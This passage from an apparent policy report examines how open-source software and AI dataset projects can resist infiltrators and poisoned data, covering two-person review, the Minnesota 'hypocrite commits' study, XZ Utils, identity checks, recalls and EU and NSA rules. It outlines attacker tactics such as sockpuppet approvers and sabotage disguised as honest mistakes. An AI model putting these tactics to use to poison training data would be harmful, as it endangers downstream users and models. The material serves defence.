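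### Approval by a second person

Under a two-person rule, nobody can publish a change until another maintainer has approved it. This blocks an attacker who has stolen one account, and an infiltrator who has no accomplice among the maintainers. It works only if the approver is independent of the person proposing the change and reviews it carefully.

An infiltrator can fake independent review by helping to promote a sockpuppet, which then approves all of the infiltrator's changes. Choosing the reviewer at random would make this harder. In a team of thirteen that includes the infiltrator and one sockpuppet, the sockpuppet would be assigned a given change only one time in twelve. However, a randomly chosen reviewer would sometimes know little about the subject.

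Maintainers have less attention for reviewing each other's code than the review rule requires. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of 12 participants from six US government agencies. In theory, if a project has 100 maintainers, some of the other 99 should be reading each person's code, but one participant said that nobody really does. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer of XZ Utils, apparently missed the stray full stop that switched off a security check in the software.

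A second reviewer who only skims a few rows of a dataset adds almost no protection. They would help more by rerunning the project's code on the original sources and approving the new version only if the result matches. Rerunning the code takes computing time and sometimes isn't possible, but it doesn't depend on recognising poisoned data by eye.

Requiring a second approver can also make small projects easier to infiltrate. Most public datasets seem to have only one maintainer. If that person has to find a second approver, they may take the first competent volunteer, who could be an infiltrator.

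### The Minnesota experiment

In 2020 Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested whether reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would notice deliberate flaws in patches. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, calls such patches "hypocrite commits". The flaws were a common kind of memory error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

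In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, the kernel developer Cook (2021) lists five patches that the university's researchers sent under false identities between 4 and 21 August 2020. Three of them contained real bugs, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The maintainers accepted none of the three, though not always because of the bugs.

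This is weak evidence that review works. If reviewers normally let through 60% of such patches, they would still reject three in a row about 6% of the time. The patches also came from strangers, and reviewers probably read a stranger's work more carefully than a colleague's.

The clean-up was more informative. In April 2021 the developer Greg Kroah-Hartman believed a new faulty patch from the university was another experiment and banned the whole institution from contributing. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board then had volunteers re-review 435 changes associated with the university. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 were correct, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and later changes had already fixed another 25. The rest were obsolete, older than the research group, or withdrawn by their author.

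So about one in seven of these apparently honest changes contained a mistake that got past the reviewers. An attacker whose sabotage looked like an ordinary mistake might hope for similar odds. The officials at the US meeting thought the most effective way to write a malicious change would be to copy a textbook example of a well-known programming weakness, because the attacker could then claim it was an accident.

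### The dispute over consent

The kernel developers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Four researchers complained to the organisers of the conference that had accepted the Minnesota paper, in a letter headed *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. In the comments under *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a notice on the Linux news site LWN, one of them defended the complaint by arguing that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that a research group can't decide for itself whether its experiment on people is ethical.

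Another commenter thought that this put a trivial nuisance in the same category as medical experiments. The commenter argued that employers regularly send their staff fake phishing emails, and that a real attacker could have sent the same patches without admitting it. Someone replied that a senior person authorises an employer's test, and that employees have usually agreed to the terms under which it takes place.

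The objectors have the better case, because the researchers could have done much the same study with permission. A project's leaders can approve a test and set its limits without telling reviewers when it will happen. The researchers withdrew the paper, and the University of Minnesota apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

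Suspicion also did some damage. Kroah-Hartman had written that the university's patches were in bad faith, but the board concluded that the recent ones appeared to be honest. Cook conceded that the wording should have separated deliberate flaws from honest mistakes. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that after all this work Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 patches. A dataset project with three volunteers could not carry out an investigation on that scale, even if it had good reason to suspect someone.

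### Separate roles and expiring permissions

A project can let one person accept changes and another publish releases. Przymus and Durieux point out that the XZ attack depended on the release archive, which Jia Tan made by hand. If Collin had built version 5.6.0 himself from the public repository, it would not have contained the script that activated the backdoor. Jia Tan could still have put the script in the repository, but more people might have seen it there. The drawback is that an urgent security fix has to wait for the second person.

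Hugging Face's roles don't separate accepting a change from releasing it, because a change is released as soon as a member with the write role accepts it. A dataset team could separate the two steps by preparing its data in one organisation and publishing from another, where only one or two people have write access. This would require extra storage and someone to copy the data.

Projects can also grant authority in stages. A Debian Maintainer can upload only the packages that a full Debian member has cleared them for, while full members can upload almost anything. Hugging Face's contributor role works similarly. Such restrictions limit the harm a newcomer can do, but they do little against an attacker who wants only one particular package or dataset.

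Expiring permissions protect against a different attacker, one who takes over an account its owner has stopped using. The attack on the npm package "is" began with a former maintainer's account, and so did the attack on Mastra if Snyk's version is right. Expiry wouldn't stop an infiltrator, who is usually among the most active people in the project. Setting permissions to expire takes little effort, but returning volunteers have to ask for their access back, and an attacker could make the same request, as one did to Jordan Harband.

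### Succession, pay and public decisions

Right9ctrl gained control of event-stream because its maintainer, Dominic Tarr, was tired of it and had nobody else to give it to. Planned succession removes that opportunity. When a Debian maintainer gives up a package, they can publicly mark it as orphaned, and other volunteers do the essential repairs until somebody adopts it. An outsider can adopt it but doesn't get upload rights at first, so a member who has them must check and upload the outsider's work.

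A university group that publishes a dataset could do something similar by agreeing, before its students graduate, that a library or foundation will hold the account. It is hard to find an institution that wants the responsibility. Even if a dataset is no longer updated, it is safer with a careful owner than with a stranger who actively maintains it.

Paying maintainers should make them less desperate for help, and money can also buy security work that volunteers don't enjoy. Participants at the US meeting cited the success of Alpha-Omega, a programme that funds open-source security, with Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs. People on the Airflow project audited the components it relies on and found or created alternatives. The case that pay makes anyone harder to deceive is weaker. By Mastra's account, the attacker got in through a current employee, and the callers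 who targeted Rust maintainers used the prospect of a job or contract as bait.

Public decisions about authority give other people a chance to object. Collin discussed Jia Tan's role partly in private, so XZ Utils users had little chance to question it at the time. A project could announce each proposed maintainer and wait two weeks before granting access. Publicity alone is a weak check, since 123 Wikipedia editors had openly supported Eostrix before a committee blocked the account. But the public process did give the committee time to act. A public process can also be unpleasant for candidates, and attackers can use a public discussion of who is overworked to choose whom to approach.

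A candidate's contribution record can be faked, so maintainers should be careful about where it comes from. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 critical projects on GitHub and found that attackers could abuse the way contributions work in 85.9% of them to make a project or profile look trustworthy. It also identified 573,043 email addresses that an attacker could claim to take credit for somebody else's past work. Signing each change cryptographically would make this harder, but 95.4% of users had never signed one. Maintainers can rely more on work they have reviewed themselves than on an impressive profile.

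### Should maintainers have to prove who they are?

The US officials disagreed about whether to check maintainers' identities. Some favoured trusting nobody by default and said that certain organisations already check the identity of every open-source maintainer whose software they use. They argued that without such checks, adversaries can easily use sockpuppets. Others considered identity checks contrary to the nature of open source, where people have a reputation instead of a known name and anyone can see how they developed the software. Customers of commercial software, by contrast, know the vendor but can't see the work.

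An identity check is probably most useful for supporting other rules. For example, requiring approval from two accounts gives little protection if one person runs both. A check would also make it harder for someone to operate fifty false contributors with AI agents. For either purpose, a project needs to know that each maintainer is a separate human, but it may not need their legal name.

A determined state could get past an identity check by using forged documents or a real person who works for it. The nearly 3,900 suspected North Korean applications for jobs at Amazon show that some operatives are willing to face an employer's checks. Checking names also would not have kept out Techyan, who became an administrator of Chinese Wikipedia without a false identity.

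Identity checks mainly burden honest people. Some volunteers use a pseudonym because their employer would object to the work, or because they have been harassed. For people living under a repressive government, being identifiable can be a security risk. A project that keeps copies of passports also has to protect them, which few volunteer projects are equipped to do.

Participants at the US meeting also mentioned banning software over inappropriate foreign influence and considering the countries associated with its maintainers. A person's country is a poor guide to their intentions, so this approach would turn away many honest contributors, and a competent attacker would claim to live somewhere else.

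Debian takes a middle course, in which existing members vouch for a newcomer's cryptographic key, traditionally after meeting them and looking at an identity document. A dataset project could ask this only of the few people who can publish releases or appoint others, and let everyone else stay pseudonymous. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false personas it would deter and how many good volunteers it would drive away, and nobody appears to have measured either.

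### How the projects' rules compare

The table compares Debian with a dataset, an evaluation suite and Hugging Face's controls for organisations. A dash means the accounts above do not include that detail.

| Practice | Debian | Common Pile | Inspect Evals | Hugging Face's controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second approval | For new packages, but not for most updates | – | An AI reviewer checks new listings, but a maintainer can waive its objections | No such setting in the guide to pull requests |
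| Limits on newcomers | Upload rights for particular packages | Outsiders can suggest changes | Only approved contributors can propose code | Contributor role, with finer control on paid plans |
| Identity | Members vouch for a newcomer's key | – | – | An organisation can verify its web domain |
| Succession | Public procedure for orphaned packages | – | One organisation took over from another | Administrators can appoint others |
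| Who can overrule a maintainer | A technical committee or a vote of the members | The organisation's administrators, or Hugging Face | Owners of the UK government's GitHub account | The organisation's administrators, or Hugging Face |

The AI projects' rules deal mainly with what outsiders may do. Debian has more rules about its own members, including ways to overrule them and to replace those who leave. It still accepted the infected version of XZ Utils, because its packagers relied on the XZ project's release archive. Debian's members can also publish most updates without anyone else's approval.

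Hugging Face could close one gap for thousands of projects at once by letting organisations require a second approval for changes to chosen repositories. Volunteers are unlikely to build this control themselves and would need it on free accounts. No administrator should be able to switch it off alone, because an attacker who took over an administrator's account would then disable it.

Someone outside the project also needs the power to step in. During the Axios attack, the project's other maintainers couldn't shut the attacker out, so npm had to act. Hugging Face has that role on its own platform. An outside institution can be slow, as the Wikimedia Foundation was with Croatian Wikipedia, and it can make mistakes that volunteers can't appeal. It also becomes a target, because anyone who captures it gains authority over every project it oversees.

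### Who could recall a poisoned dataset?

Any member with the write role in a Hugging Face organisation can delete a bad dataset, and Hugging Face can disable it. If the poisoner is the only maintainer, users depend on Hugging Face to disable the dataset. An attacker can also abuse the power to withdraw versions, as happened in the arrayref case. Projects should therefore require two people to agree before withdrawing a widely used version, except in an emergency.

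Warning people about malicious files is harder than deleting them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how users of the image-recognition library Ultralytics warned one another in 2024. Some noticed that the published package didn't match its repository. Developers whose programs used the library separately reported finding cryptocurrency mining in their own applications. The main discussion had more than 150 interactions. The study also reports that a flaw can take up to 392 days to appear in a formal vulnerability database, so these informal threads are often the first warning.

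A poisoned dataset would produce no such obvious symptom, and a dishonest maintainer on Hugging Face could hide comments about it. Nguyen and colleagues also read 753 security discussions from AI projects and found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution. A project would benefit from a second place to post warnings, outside its maintainers' control.

The project also has to know whom to warn. Hugging Face lets maintainers require users to log in and share their contact details before downloading a dataset. BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, does this for The Stack, a large collection of source code. Its terms require users to move to the newest usable version when the maintainers announce one, so that programmers can have their code removed. A project could use the same arrangement to recall poisoned data. But nobody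 can easily check that users comply, and a recall doesn't change models already trained on the old version. Registration also puts some people off, and it misses those who get a copy from someone else.

After a recall, somebody has to find everything else the suspect contributed. The Linux board's search missed a personal Gmail account that a visiting student had used to send four patches, which the University of Minnesota pointed out. Contributions would be much harder to trace if an attacker used several sockpuppets, and might be impossible to trace if a dataset project had erased its history.

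### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices. Most of its obligations take effect on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

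The Act creates a category with lighter obligations for "open-source software stewards". A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives lasting support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws, and to cooperate with the authorities on request. Stewards don't face administrative fines for breaking these rules, according to the European Commission.

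What a steward has to report depends on what it does for the project. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that a steward that only manages a project's brand or collects donations has no duty to report. If it runs the project's servers, it must report severe incidents that affect the software's security and, where appropriate, tell users. If it also supplies engineers, it must report flaws that it knows attackers are exploiting.

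These duties could help with a recall, because they make a named organisation responsible for telling people. They would do less to stop an infiltrator, since Article 24 doesn't require a second approval, a succession plan or any check on who becomes a maintainer.

The Act probably doesn't reach most volunteer datasets. It defines software as computer code, and a collection of text isn't code, although a script that comes with it might be. A steward must also be a legal person, which an informal group of volunteers is not. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance of 27 July, confirms that a natural person who offers a free version of a program falls outside the Act. In the draft's example, a developer publishes a free library on a public package repository and collects donations, and neither the developer nor the repository has any obligations.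 This lets volunteers accept money for their work without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

Evaluation suites are closer to the Act's scope because they are mostly code. A nonprofit that maintains one could be a steward if companies are meant to use the suite commercially, depending on the details. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* notes that not every project needs a steward.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to take due care in checking the open-source components they build into their products, even when the volunteers who wrote those components have no duties under it. This might lead a company to ask who maintains a library. It is less clear whether a dataset counts as a component of a product whose model was trained on it. The European Commission has said it may publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act.

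### The 2025 guidance on AI data

On 22 May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners published guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The partners were the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three main concerns as the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from.

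The ten steps in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) include using reliable sources, recording where data came from, signing changes and restricting access. These steps help an organisation protect its copy of a public dataset. They are less useful against a false or captured maintainer, who already has access and can sign a poisoned version.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence companies, federal agencies, and the owners of national security systems and critical infrastructure. It doesn't list volunteer projects, which can follow the advice, but it comes with no money or staff.

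Large customers could still pass the advice on by refusing data that lacks a clear history, though the US officials' experience with software suggests that this is difficult. They described vendors who resisted supplying a full list of their products' components and argued that, without a direct government requirement, agencies couldn't compel them. An agency has even less power over volunteers who publish a dataset for free and have no contract with it.
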